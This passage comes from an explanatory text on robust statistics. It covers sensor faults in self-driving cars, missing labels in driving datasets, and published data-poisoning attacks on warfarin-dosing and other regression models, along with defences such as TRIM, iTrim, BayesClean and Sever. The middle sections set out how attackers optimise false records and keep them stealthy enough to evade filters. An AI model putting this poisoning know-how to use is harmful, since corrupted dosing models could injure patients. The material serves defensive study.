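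On the road, wrong matches can easily be in the majority and consistent with one another. Carlone's example is a large moving object in front of the camera. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second follows a lorry travelling at 9. Of 100 matches, 60 are on the lorry, 30 are on buildings and 10 are random mistakes. In the 0.1 seconds between scans, the buildings ahead get 1 metre closer and the lorry only 0.1 metres. The largest consistent group is on the lorry, so RANSAC estimates the car's speed at 1 metre per second. The median gives the same answer, and a certificate would confirm that this estimate fits the matches best.

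For such cases, Carlone recommends methods that return a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth with high probability. The list here would contain 1 and 10 metres per second, and the car would need other information, such as the speed of its wheels, to choose between them. When Carlone tested one of these methods on data containing several motions, it recovered all of them.

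### Missing pedestrians in the training data

A car must also recognise what it detects. Object detectors learn this from images in which people have drawn and labelled a box around each car, pedestrian or cyclist. During training, the program usually treats everything outside the boxes as background. If an annotator overlooks a pedestrian, the program penalises the detector for finding that person. An outlier rule can't flag the mistake because the overlooked pedestrian has no record to examine.

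*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2026) checked the labels in several public image sets, including two of street scenes, KITTI and Cityscapes. Some annotators marked every object they could find, others drew boxes around the objects, and at least 11 people judged what each box contained. The number of objects rose from 39,597 to 63,348 in KITTI and from 62,649 to 65,856 in Cityscapes. The researchers compared the old and new labels by two standards. The broad one counts any object whose class has a probability of at least 50%, based on the annotators' answers. The strict one requires a probability of at least 80% and a height of at least 40 pixels.

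| Errors in the original labels | KITTI, broad | KITTI, strict | Cityscapes, broad | Cityscapes, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object | 22,710 | 961 | 5,249 | 2,229 |
| Badly placed box | 7,167 | 2,174 | 2,385 | 1,318 |
| Wrong class | 1,026 | 479 | 85 | 56 |

The strict count of objects missing from KITTI's labels is 961, only 4% of the broad count of 22,710. Most of the missing objects were small or hard to identify, and many lay in regions marked "don't care", where KITTI's creators had chosen not to label objects. Calling all 22,710 mistakes would therefore be unfair to the original annotators. The 961 are more worrying, since a person 40 pixels tall is usually easy to see. Experts who reviewed samples of the images estimated that the new KITTI labels still missed 11.6% of visible objects, compared with 41.5% for the old ones.

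The researchers scored six existing detectors against both sets of labels. The score, average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false detections. On KITTI, RT-DETR, which was trained on the original labels, fell from 78.5 to 27.3. Two others trained in the same way also lost more than half their scores. Grounding DINO, which can search for any object named in words and had no special training on KITTI, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth to first. The rankings changed much less on the other image sets, and on Cityscapes all six scores rose by 2 to 10 points.

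The most likely explanation is that the three trained detectors had learned the patterns in KITTI's labels, including which objects to ignore. Detections that counted as false under the old labels could also count as correct under the new ones, which would raise Grounding DINO's score. The researchers did not retrain the three detectors on the new labels, so the comparison shows that bad labels can greatly distort a test score, but not how many more pedestrians a detector would find if it learned from better labels.

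An earlier audit, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), looked only at pedestrians. It examined 1,497 KITTI images with 896 labelled pedestrians. Outside the "don't care" regions, and counting only people at least 25 pixels tall, it found 228 missing pedestrians and 156 badly placed boxes. As with children's weights, the error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. The number of missing pedestrians varied from 42 to 683 with the minimum size, the required agreement between annotators and whether the "don't care" regions counted.

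Correcting labels takes a lot of time, and shortening the process can make the labels worse. Asking 11 people whether a box contained a pedestrian took 38 seconds of their combined time, while the full procedure took about 125 seconds per box. The shorter procedure introduced several hundred new errors, more than it removed.

Automatic checks can reduce the work by comparing a detector's output with the labels and sending disagreements to a reviewer. In the 2025 audit, one detector found at most 186 of the 330 label errors and the other at most 260. Under looser conditions, up to 66% of the errors went unnoticed. A detector trained on incomplete labels may well miss the same small or half-hidden people that the annotators missed.

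The 2026 study compared several ways of choosing which disagreements to review. Checking all of them would catch nearly every error, but fewer than 2% of the checks on the street scenes would find one. Sorting them by the detector's confidence worked best. With the threshold set to best balance errors found against false alarms, this method found 62% of KITTI's errors, and 57% of its alarms were correct. On Cityscapes the figures were 44% and 28%. Three specialised methods did worse, although they had performed well on artificial errors. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) reports that a detector trained on simulated errors gave better results on both simulated and real ones, but the 2026 comparison did not include it. Alarms in these driving datasets are correct far more often than alarms for mislabelled blood samples, partly because the errors are much more common.

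Boxes can also be wrong in a consistent way. A laser scanner sweeps across a scene, so it records different parts at slightly different moments. If an annotator treats the whole scan as recorded at once, the box for a moving vehicle will be in the wrong place. At 25 metres per second, a car moves 2.5 metres in a tenth of a second. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found boxes misplaced by up to 2.5 metres in driving data, including the public datasets Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes, with the largest errors on fast-moving objects. The errors changed detectors' test scores by more than the typical gain of a new method over the previous best. Because these labels can look consistent with one another, a detector trained and tested on them can score well while putting fast cars in the wrong place.

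### Deceiving a sensor that works

Attackers can also give a sensor false information, which engineers call spoofing. False satellite signals can make a receiver calculate the wrong position. False light pulses can make a laser scanner record an object where there is none, or interfere with its detection of a real one. Park, Weimer and Lee (2017), in *Resilient Linear Classification*, point out that encryption and authentication within the car are not enough, because the attacker alters the sensor's surroundings and the sensor correctly measures what reaches it. Spoofed readings can also end up in training data if the car's software learns from its own recordings. The study's experiments tested an irregular-heartbeat detector, so they don't measure how far spoofing can mislead a car.

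The main defence against a false position is to compare it with measurements from sensors that do not depend on satellites. If the wheel sensors measure 15 metres of travel straight ahead in the past second, and the satellite receiver places the car 40 metres to the left, the car can ignore the receiver. This check weakens with distance because errors in the wheel measurements add up. If they amount to 1% of the distance travelled, then after a kilometre the car cannot rule out a false position 10 metres from its true one. The car can correct the accumulated error by matching its surroundings to a map.

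Similarly, a car can check a laser detection against its cameras and radar. A solid obstacle should normally show up on more than one sensor and move plausibly from one scan to the next. Like the finger-prick test for a glucose sensor, both defences use a second measurement from a different source.

### Two sensors, three sensors and a shared fault

When two sensors measure the same quantity, a disagreement can reveal a fault but not which sensor is wrong. If one gives a distance of 40 metres and the other 12, the car has to slow down, rely on other information or guess. With three sensors, it can take the median, so readings of 40, 41 and 12 metres give 40. But if two sensors are faulty and agree, the median will be their wrong reading.

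Voting works well against independent faults. Suppose each of three sensors fails on one trip in 1,000, independently of the others. At least two will fail on about three trips in a million. If a shared fault also affects all three at once on one trip in 10,000, it adds 100 failures per million trips, or about 97% of the failures that voting doesn't prevent. Adding a fourth or fifth sensor of the same kind would hardly help.

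Three identical cameras can all miss a pedestrian in fog or low sun, and sensors from one factory can share a defect, as the Libre 3 glucose sensors did. Separate detectors can make the same mistake if they were trained on the same incomplete labels. Combining cameras, radar and laser scanners reduces these risks because different conditions affect each type of sensor, but they still share a fault if they all depend on the same wrong map.

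The car also needs a rule for when its sensors disagree about an obstacle. Suppose two independent detectors each miss one obstacle in 100 and raise one false alarm every 1,000 kilometres. If the car brakes when either detects something, it misses only one obstacle in 10,000 but brakes needlessly twice every 1,000 kilometres. If it brakes only when both agree, needless stops almost disappear, but it misses about two obstacles in 100. Sudden braking on a motorway can itself cause a crash, so the car can't act on every alarm.

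A second sensor is useful only if the software reads it. The Boeing 737 MAX airliner had two sensors measuring angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but its flight-control software, MCAS, used only one of them on each flight. In October 2018 and March 2019, a false high reading led MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly, and the two crashes killed 346 people. MCAS followed fixed rules rather than a model learned from data, so the fault lay in how it used a live measurement. Boeing's revised version compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree too much. Two sensors are enough because the pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS, whereas a self-driving car with no one at the wheel must still steer and brake when its sensors disagree.

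## Poisoned training data for a warfarin dose model

Security researchers have tested the effect of deliberately poisoning the training data of models that recommend doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too low a dose leaves the patient at risk of a clot, and too high a dose can cause serious bleeding.

*Warfarin dosing strategies evolution and its progress* explains that researchers derive dosing formulas by linear regression, using patients' genes and details such as age, weight and other medicines. Doctors use the formulas to choose a first dose. Much of the data comes from a consortium that pooled the records of more than 5,700 patients from 22 research groups in 11 countries, according to *Pharmacogenetic studies with oral anticoagulants*. The same review reports that the known genetic and other factors explain only about half of the variation in dose between patients.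 Even a model trained on accurate records therefore makes large errors, so a falsified dose in the training data may not stand out.

### An attacker who knows the model

*Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) was the first systematic study of poisoning attacks on linear regression. Its warfarin data set covered 5,700 patients, but the researchers used only 1,400 records to match the size of their smallest data set. Each record had 67 features. The researchers split each feature with several categories, such as a gene variant, into yes-or-no columns, which gave the models 167 inputs.

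The researchers tested four linear models: ordinary least squares, ridge, LASSO and elastic net. The last three penalize large coefficients to keep a model with many inputs from fitting random noise. They trained each model on a third of the records and kept the rest for validation and testing. If that split applied to the 1,400 records, each model learned from about 467 genuine patients, fewer than three per input.

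They then added false records, which made up between 4% and 20% of the training data. They call this share the poisoning rate, which is the contamination fraction ε. In the strongest version of the attack, the attacker knows the genuine training data and how the model fits them. The attacker can choose every value in a false record, but only within the range of the genuine data. Every false value therefore passes a range check, and no false record can be as extreme as the 160 kg child.

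The attacker has to solve one optimisation inside another. If D is the genuine training data, P the false records and V a set of clean records for measuring the damage, the problem is to

choose P to maximise error(V, θ), where θ minimises loss(D and P together, θ).

The inner problem is ordinary training, which finds the coefficients θ that best fit the mixed file. The outer problem is the attacker's search for the false records that make those coefficients as harmful as possible. The two are hard to separate because any change to a false record also changes the fitted model. Jagielski and colleagues searched for damaging records by calculating how small changes to them would affect the fit. Choosing the false dose along with the other values generally did more damage than choosing only the other values.

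### How far the doses moved

At a poisoning rate of 20%, the attack on LASSO changed the recommended dose by 139% or more for half of the patients, and by 359% or more for a tenth of them. The paper calls the 139% an average in one place and the 359% a maximum in another, but its table lists both as quantiles of the changes.

| Share of patients | Smallest change in dose, ridge | Smallest change in dose, LASSO |
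|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 37% |
| 75% | 88% | 93% |
| 50% | 151% | 139% |
| 25% | 274% | 224% |
| 10% | 460% | 359% |

With LASSO, the average dose change among the worst-affected half of patients must have been at least 209%, far above the smallest change in that half. Ridge, which the paper's summary of the damage omits, had larger changes than LASSO from the median up.

A dose cannot fall by more than 100%, so unless the poisoned models recommended negative doses, they more than doubled the dose for over half of the patients. The median recommendation before the attack was 30 mg a week, and an increase of 139% would raise that to 72 mg. Only a tenth of the original recommendations were above 52.5 mg, so doctors would probably notice a model that recommended such large increases for many patients. At a lower poisoning rate of 8%, half of the patients' doses still changed by about 75%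 or more.

### What 2% of false records can do

In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) studied a weaker attacker, who doesn't know which model the victim will use and has seen only data similar to the training data. The false records combined realistic patient details with doses from the wrong end of the permitted range. The researchers added these records to the warfarin data at a rate of 2% and trained seven models.

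They compared each recommended dose with the dose the patient needed, and counted it as acceptable if it was within 20% of that dose. The table shows four of the models. The errors are presumably in milligrams per week.

| Model | Average error, clean data | Average error, 2% poison | Change in number of acceptable doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 8.49 | 11.20 | −22% |
| Ridge | 8.49 | 10.99 | −22% |
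| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | −11% |
| Huber's method | 8.40 | 8.46 | +1% |

Across all seven models, the median increase in error was 29%, and the median fall in acceptable doses was 21%. These results can't be compared directly with the 2018 ones, which measured how far the poisoned model's recommendations moved from the clean model's. But an extra error of 2 or 3 mg a week would be much harder for a doctor to notice than a doubled dose.

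Huber's method was almost unaffected by Müller and colleagues' false records, but it failed badly in the 2018 experiments. On a set of house prices, the attack multiplied a ridge model's squared error by 60, and the error with Huber's method was another 3.3 times higher. This is probably due to the weakness to leverage described in the first section. Müller and colleagues' false records had ordinary inputs and a wildly wrong dose, so their residuals were large and Huber's loss limited their pull. Jagielski and colleagues also chose the inputs, so they could combine values that are each possible into a very unusual patient, whose leverage pulls the fit close enough to keep the residual small.

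### Fit, trim and fit again

Jagielski and colleagues also proposed a defence, TRIM, which applies trimming to regression. Suppose a file of N records contains n genuine ones. TRIM works as follows:

1. It picks n of the N records at random and fits the model to them.
2. It calculates the residual of every record in the file, including those it left out.
3. It keeps the n records with the smallest residuals.
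4. It fits the model again to those n records.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the error on the selected records stops falling.

This procedure always ends. Neither selecting the records with the smallest residuals nor refitting the model to them can increase the error on the selected records. Since a file has only finitely many possible selections, the error must eventually stop falling. In the experiments, the procedure took a few dozen rounds at most, and about 0.02 seconds on the warfarin data.

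TRIM kept the squared error of ridge and LASSO within 1% of the unpoisoned models' error on all three data sets. In the most favourable comparisons, its error was 75 times lower than RANSAC's and almost 1,300 times lower than that of Huber's method.

TRIM can also stop at a wrong answer, as it can with the six dosing records from the first section. Five are correct, so n is 5. The first random selection has a one in six chance of leaving out the 160 kg child, in which case the line is correct and the false record stays out.

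Any other starting selection includes the false record, which flattens the line and so has a residual of only 1 or 2 mg. The largest residual then belongs to the 10 kg or the 18 kg child. TRIM drops that child's correct record, fits the remaining five and finds no better record to drop. The final line has a total squared error of more than 1,900, compared with zero for the correct selection. Running TRIM from 25 random starts and keeping the result with the lowest error would find the correct line about 99% of the time. In a large file, however, a random selection almost never leaves out every false record, so TRIM has to improve on a contaminated start.

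### What the error bound covers

Jagielski and colleagues proved a limit on the damage that remains after ideal trimming. Let α be the number of poisoned records divided by the number of clean ones. The model's mean squared error on a certain group of clean records is then at most

1 + α/(1 − α)

times the training loss of a model fitted to clean data alone. For least squares, that loss is simply the mean squared error.

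A poisoning rate of 20% corresponds to an α of 0.25, not 0.2. If a file has 100 genuine records and 25 false ones, the poisoning rate is 25/125 but α is 25/100, so the factor is 1.33. The paper gives a factor of 1.25 for α = 20%, which corresponds to a poisoning rate of only 16.7%.

To prove this for least squares, suppose the clean model has a total squared error of E on the 100 genuine records. The best possible selection of 100 records has a total error of at most E, because the 100 genuine records are one of the options. At most 25 of the selected records are false, so at least 75 are genuine. The total error on those 75 is at most E, so their average error is at most E/75, or 1.33 times E/100. The bound holds however the attacker chose the false records.

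The bound applies only to the global optimum, the best possible selection of training points, which TRIM may not reach. In the dosing example, the clean model has no error, so the bound is zero, but TRIM usually stops at a line with a large error.

The bound also covers only 75 of the 100 genuine patients in this case. Jagielski and colleagues argue that the error on this group should be close to the error on all clean records if α is small. But the method selects records for their small residuals, so the 75 are not a random sample. The patients it leaves out may be those who need unusually high or low doses, and the bound does not limit the error for them.

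Finally, both TRIM and the bound require the number of false records, which a defender would not normally know.

### Guessing how many records are false

Müller and colleagues tested how TRIM performs when the defender misjudges the poisoning rate. They poisoned three data sets, including the warfarin one, at 4% and ran TRIM with assumed rates from 0% to 10%. The error on new cases increased when the assumed rate was too low, because false records stayed in the file, and when it was too high, because TRIM removed genuine ones. Defenders would usually choose such a setting by testing several values on held-out data, but data held out from a poisoned file also contain false records.

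Their alternative, iTrim, runs TRIM with a series of assumed rates and measures the error on the records it keeps. On the warfarin data, this error fell steeply until the assumed rate reached the true one, then hardly changed. iTrim therefore uses the first rate at which the error has almost stopped falling. With 2% poison, it brought the median error of the seven models back to 8.51, compared with 8.49 on clean data, and the median loss of acceptable doses back to zero.

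The error bends sharply because the false doses were extreme. Once iTrim has removed them all, the largest remaining residuals come from genuine patients and are much smaller. If false and genuine records had residuals of similar size, the error would fall smoothly, and iTrim would have no clear place to stop.

### Less extreme poison in larger amounts

An attacker can often do the same damage with many small changes as with a few large ones. Suppose 100 similar patients need an average of 30 mg of warfarin a week, with a standard deviation of 10 mg. Adding 100 mg to one patient's dose raises the average by 1 mg, but puts that dose about ten standard deviations above the average. Adding 5 mg to the doses of 20 patients also raises the average by 1 mg, but moves each of those doses by only half a standard deviation.

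Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, argue that a realistic attacker would choose the second approach, because a defender who discovers the poison can throw away the whole training set. They point out that defences which reject extreme values can detect the 2018 attacks. Their own attacker maximises

w × damage − (1 − w) × risk of detection,

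where w is between 0 and 1. At w = 1 the attacker cares only about damage. As w falls, the false records move closer to the pattern of the genuine ones.

The researchers tested this on data about loans, heart disease, house prices and household energy use, with up to 45% of the training records poisoned. Lower values of w made the attack less conspicuous but also less damaging to an undefended model. The defences also worked less well at lower values. At w = 0.1, most of those tested, including TRIM, Huber's method and Sever (which was designed for data with many variables), left the model less accurate than no defence at all. Even at w = 1, some defences helped only when less than about 15% of the data were poisoned.

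A defence can increase the damage through swamping. With enough poison in the file, TRIM keeps the false records and deletes genuine ones, which moves the line even further. In a simulated example, this began at about 24% poison, even though TRIM was given the exact number of false records.

The experimental settings explain some of the poor results on real data. Some of the competing defences need an assumed poisoning rate, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set these to reject 40% of the records, whatever the true rate was. If only 5% of a file is poisoned, this deletes at least 37% of the genuine records. A defender with a better estimate of the rate could have done less harm. Huber's method does not delete any records, so the setting does not explain why it also did poorly on three of the four data sets.

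*Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) describes a similar problem in databases that use regression to predict where an entry is stored. The false entries are right next to genuine ones, so they are hard for Huber's method or RANSAC to detect.

### Using the model's uncertainty

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' own defence, BayesClean, doesn't need an assumed number of false records. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which calculates how plausible different lines are in light of the data instead of returning only the best one. For each patient, this gives a predicted dose and a variance:

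predictive variance = noise in the data + uncertainty about the line at that patient's inputs.

With clean data, the second term shrinks as the file grows, because each added record reduces the uncertainty about the line. The method estimates the first term from the data. False records that disagree with the genuine ones increase this estimate, so the predictions become less certain.

BayesClean sorts records by their distance from the prediction, measured in predictive standard deviations. In the experiments, it accepted records within 0.5, flagged those between 0.5 and 1.5 for inspection and rejected those beyond 1.5. Poisoned data widens the accepted band, which makes BayesClean more likely to keep genuine records that fit the distorted line badly. The wider band can also let in more false records.

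In the tests on linear models, BayesClean did about as well as the other defences against small amounts of conspicuous poison. It did better than most once more than 20–30% of the records were false, even when the attacker tried to avoid detection. A competing method that had a small set of trusted records also did well, except on the house-price data. The neural networks were harder to protect, and defences often made them less accurate.

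BayesClean could discard many genuine patients' records. The researchers rejected all the flagged records without inspecting them. If errors are normally distributed and the accepted band extends half a standard deviation on either side of the prediction, the method would keep only 38% of the records in a clean file and discard the other 62%. The fitted line might hardly move, because the method would remove similar numbers of records from above and below it, but the patients with the most unusual needs would disappear from the training data. If the method rejected only the records beyond the wider limit, it would remove about 13% and leave another 48% for someone to inspect.

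The attacker in these experiments also targeted an undefended model and did not know which defence the victim would use, so the results don't show how BayesClean would perform against an attacker who designed the false records to fit inside its band. The researchers didn't test BayesClean on warfarin data either.

### Who could plant the records

Both warfarin attacks were experiments on copies of the data, and neither paper reports a real case of someone poisoning a dosing model. Müller and colleagues suggest several possible motives, including a doctor's or nurse's desire to harm patients and a company's desire to damage a competitor.

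An attacker may not need access to the real training data. When Jagielski and colleagues designed their false warfarin records using a different sample of patients, the damage was 9% greater for LASSO and 30% greater for ridge than when they used the real training data. Keeping the training data secret would therefore offer little protection if similar data are available elsewhere.

Getting enough false records into the file is harder. Müller and colleagues count 59 contributors to the warfarin data, who supplied an average of 1.7% each. One dishonest contributor with an average share could therefore come close to the 2% poisoning rate in their experiment, but a rate of 20% would require about 12 working together. The 22 research groups supplied an average of 4.5% each, so four or five whole groups would have to take part to reach 20%. Some contributors may have supplied much more than the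 average, but a rate of 20% still seems unlikely for a data set of this kind.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues defend high poisoning rates by arguing that many sensors come from the same few suppliers and share the same security flaws, so an attacker who can take over one can take over others with little extra effort. This is plausible for networked glucose sensors, but much less so for patient records collected by separate research groups.

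To affect patients, false doses in the training data must also go undetected when the formula is tested. Researchers usually test a new formula on a separate, smaller group by comparing its predictions with the doses those patients actually took. The 20% attack would be obvious in this test. The 2% attack would raise the average error from about 8.5 to 11 mg a week, which an experienced researcher might notice if the test data came from a trustworthy source.

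A dishonest contributor's records can be detected by their shared source even when no single record looks suspicious. An average contributor supplied about 97 of the 5,700 patients. If errors are normally distributed with an average absolute error of 8.5 mg a week, the mean residual of 97 honest records would have a standard error of about 1.1 mg. If one contributor's doses were 5 mg too high on average, their mean residual would be more than four standard errors from zero. TRIM, iTrim and BayesClean evaluate records one at a time, without using information about who supplied them.

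This comparison would also catch an honest contributor who made the same mistake in every record. But an attacker could evade it by raising some doses and lowering others, so that the slope of the fitted line changes but the mean dose doesn't. Refitting the model without each contributor in turn would be a better test for this kind of attack. Either test could also flag an honest hospital whose patients differ genetically from the rest, and deleting its records would make the model worse for those patients.

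## Corrupted records in data with thousands of variables

The warfarin models had 167 inputs. A genetic test can record 10,000 or more values for each patient, and drug designers may describe a molecule by hundreds of chemical properties. With this many variables, a few false records can change a model substantially even though each record looks normal on its own.

### Why distance from the centre fails

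One way to check a record with many variables is to measure its distance from the centre of the data. Suppose the data has d independent variables, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The squared distance is the sum of d squared values that average 1 each, so a typical record lies about √d from the centre. With 10,000 variables, this distance is 100. If the variables are also normally distributed, nearly every record lies between 98 and 102 from the centre, and no record is close to average on every variable.

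In data with 10,000 independent, normally distributed variables, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, a correct record typically lies at a distance of about 100 from the mean. An error that makes one value 20 standard deviations too high raises this distance only to about 102. Checking the variables one at a time would find that error, but a limit of three standard deviations would also flag about 27 values in a typical correct record.

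Suppose someone adds false records to a file with 10,000 variables, and every value in those records is one standard deviation above the mean. Each value is ordinary, and each record lies √10,000, or 100, standard deviations from the centre, just like a normal one. If these records make up 1% of the file, the mean of each variable rises by only 0.01 standard deviations. But all 10,000 means move together, so the centre of the data moves by 0.01 × 100, or one standard deviation of a single variable. The average of a risk score that adds all the values with equal weight would rise by one standard deviation of that score.

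Using the median of each variable makes things slightly worse. Each median rises by about 0.0127, so the centre moves by 1.27. Diakonikolas and Kane explain in their survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) that most natural extensions of the median can be wrong by an amount proportional to ε√d, which grows with the number of variables. John Tukey's extension avoids this growth, but no known method can compute it in a reasonable time for data with many variables.

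### Looking for a shared direction

The false records are easy to find as a group because they all lie in the same direction from the centre. Measured along that direction, the correct records have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, while the false ones all lie at 100. The variance of the whole file along it is therefore

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99.99.

Standard software can calculate the direction in which a data set varies most, so an analyst doesn't need to know the direction in advance. The false records are obvious once the analyst has it.

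False records in random directions are much harder to find, but they do much less harm. In a file of a million records, 10,000 false ones at distance 100 in random directions would mostly cancel out and move the centre by only about 0.01. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that a method therefore doesn't have to find every false record, only those that together have a large effect.

The analyst also needs enough records, because chance alone makes data vary more in some directions than in others. In a clean file of n records, the greatest variance in any direction is about (1 + √(d/n))² instead of 1. With 10,000 variables and 1,000 records this is about 17, so ten false records that raise the variance in one direction to 100 still stand out. Detecting smaller errors requires more records. If a faulty batch of chemicals raised every reading in 1% of the samples by a tenth of a standard deviation,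 the variance along the shared direction would double, and the analyst would need tens of thousands of records to distinguish this from chance.

A guarantee that covers every possible arrangement of false records requires far more data. Diakonikolas and Kane give two results for data with d variables and a fraction ε of false records. If the clean data have a known variance in every direction and no more extreme values than a normal distribution, the number of records must be on the order of d/ε², and the remaining error is roughly proportional to ε. If only an upper limit on the variance is known, d/ε records are enough, but the error is proportional to √ε. For 10,000 variables and 1% false records, these formulas give 100 million and 1 million records, leaving out constants and logarithms, and few medical studies have even 1 million.

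### Filtering

*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) introduced a filter based on this idea, and Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, reduced the number of records it needs. To estimate the centre of a data set, the filter works as follows:

1. It calculates the mean and the direction of greatest variance.
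2. If the variance in that direction is no larger than clean data would allow, it stops and returns the mean.
3. Otherwise, it measures how far each record lies from the centre along that direction.
4. It finds a distance beyond which there are more records than clean data could plausibly produce, and removes them.
5. It returns to the first step.

In the example above, the first round finds that 1% of the records lie about 100 standard deviations from the rest. Removing them brings the variance back to about 1, so the filter stops.

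The stopping rule limits the harm from any false records that remain. If a fraction ε of the records are false, they can move the mean by s only by lying s/ε away on average in that direction, which adds about ε(s/ε)², or s²/ε, to the variance. With 1% false records, moving the mean by 1 adds 100 to the variance, and moving it by 0.1 adds 1. If the filter stops only when the variance in every direction is below 2, the remaining false records can't have moved the mean by much more than 0.1.

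The filter also removes some correct records, and the theory guarantees only that it tends to remove more false records than correct ones. The filter may need many rounds if the false records form groups in different directions. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) notes that most filters may need about as many rounds as there are variables, though newer ones need far fewer.

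Diakonikolas and colleagues tested the filter on simulated data with 100 to 400 variables, 10% false records and 1,000 records per variable. The filter's error was almost the same as that from averaging only the correct records. The errors of the ordinary mean, RANSAC and a rule that removes distant records all grew with the number of variables.

A direct implementation of the 2016 version of the filter removed no outliers in many realistic cases, because its limits were too cautious. The researchers therefore tuned the cutoff until the filter removed between half and one and a half times the assumed number of false records. Like TRIM, this version needs an estimate of how many records are false.

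### A genetic map of Europe

The same researchers tried a version of the filter on real genetic data. An earlier study had analysed the DNA of 1,387 Europeans at about half a million positions and plotted each person along the two directions in which the data varied most. The plot looked like a map of Europe, with people from neighbouring countries close together.

Diakonikolas and colleagues added false records to a version of the data reduced to 20 variables. The two directions of greatest variation then mostly reflected the false records, and the map disappeared. Removing the most distant records didn't bring it back, but the filter recovered most of it. Only one of the other methods they tried produced a recognisable map.

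The filter also removed the records of some real people, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The researchers attribute this to the data including few people from these regions, with only four from Turkey, and consider it reasonable for a robust method to treat them as outliers in a mostly Western European sample. That may be acceptable when drawing a map, but in a medical study it could remove the patients doctors know least about.

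This test was easier than cleaning a raw genetic file. The earlier study had calculated the 20 variables from data without the false records, whereas an analyst would have to reduce half a million variables with the false records still in the file. The test also had too few records for the theory to cover it. The theory requires on the order of d²/ε² records to estimate how the data vary in every direction, and not just their centre, where d is the number of variables and ε is the fraction of false records. With 20 variables and 10% false records, that is about 40,000 people.

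### From averages to models

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) extended filtering from averages to fitted models. It examines each record's gradient, a list of numbers showing how the record's error would change if each of the model's coefficients increased slightly. The gradient shows how strongly the record pulls the model and in which direction. In linear regression with squared error, the gradient is proportional to the record's residual multiplied by its input values, so its size reflects both residual and leverage.

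When an ordinary model has finished training, the pulls of all the records balance. If false records have moved the model, they must be pulling one way while the correct ones pull it back. Sever looks for this pattern:

1. It fits the model to all the records.
2. It calculates the gradient of each record and subtracts the average gradient.
3. It finds the direction in which the gradients vary most.
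4. It scores each record by the square of its gradient's length along that direction.
5. It removes the records with the highest scores, fits the model again and repeats.

In the version with a proven guarantee, the filter uses a random cutoff and stops when the gradients no longer vary too much in any direction. In the experiments, Sever instead removed a fixed share of the records in each of a fixed number of rounds. Apart from refitting the model, finding the direction in the third step takes the most computation.

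Sever fails in the dosing example from the first section because of masking. On the flat line, the 160 kg child has a residual of 2.7 mg, so the record's pull on the slope is 2.7 × 160, or 432. The 18 kg child's correct record has a residual of 39.9 mg and a pull of 39.9 × 18, or 718, so it gets the highest score and Sever removes it. Sever works best when the false records pull in the same direction and the correct ones pull in many different directions.

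### Drug molecules and spam

In the drug-design experiment, researchers trained a linear model (ridge regression) to predict molecules' activity against a protein. The data described 4,084 molecules by 410 properties, and they kept 1,000 molecules for testing. A ridge model's coefficients depend on the measured activities only through the sum, over all records, of each molecule's properties multiplied by its activity. To make the model useless, the researchers designed false records that would add roughly the opposite of this sum. If the two cancel exactly, every coefficient is zero and the model predicts the same activity for every molecule.

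The spam experiment used 4,137 training emails and 1,035 test emails from the energy company Enron, each described by 5,116 variables. The model was a support vector machine, which separates two classes with a boundary. The false emails came from an attack by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018). They found in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that poisoned data designed to evade common filters can get past them.

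The researchers compared Sever with six alternatives. One removed nothing, and one was RANSAC. Each of the other four removed the records that ranked highest on a different measure: error, gradient size, distance from the centre of the inputs, or distance from the centre of the gradients.

| Experiment | Error on clean data | Error with Sever | Error with the alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug activity, 10% false records (mean squared error) | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.51–2.33 |
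| Spam, 1% false records (share of emails misclassified) | 3% | 7.3% | 13.4–20.5% |

The false records raised the error in predicting drug activity by 15% with Sever and by 23–89% with the alternatives. Most of the alternatives did worse than removing nothing because they mainly deleted correct records, as TRIM can. RANSAC would need samples of at least 410 records here. If 10% of the records are false, the chance that a sample contains none of them is 0.9^410, or about 2 in 10 billion billion.

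Sever had an advantage on the drug data only when more than about 5.5% of the records were false. At 10%, however, it removed 5% of the file in each of four rounds, or nearly a fifth in total, and at least half of the removed records must have been genuine. If the deleted molecules were unusual ones, the test error would not necessarily reflect their loss.

The spam result is Sever's worst across 96 versions of the attack. With 3% false emails, its worst error rose to 13.5%. The researchers found that in some attacks, the model classified some of the false emails correctly after the first fit. Those emails had a gradient of zero, so Sever could not detect them until it had removed other false emails and refitted the model. A third round of removal reduced the error to 7.4% or less in the six troublesome attacks. However, the researchers chose the third round after seeing the test errors,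 which a defender without trusted test data could not do.

### A limit on every method

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that no method can guarantee a target error t unless the attacker controls less than t/(1 + t) of the records. (They write ε for the target error, not for the contamination fraction.) To guarantee 90% accuracy, for example, fewer than 1/11 of the records, or about 9%, may be malicious.

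The proof constructs two situations that produce the same file. Suppose a model must learn which patients have a disease from a file with 110 patients labelled ill and 110 labelled healthy. Two rare gene variants, U and W, matter. Either U causes the disease and W is harmless, or the reverse. The file contains the following patients:

| Label | Variant U | Variant W | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 10 | 10 | 90 |
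| Healthy | 10 | 10 | 90 |

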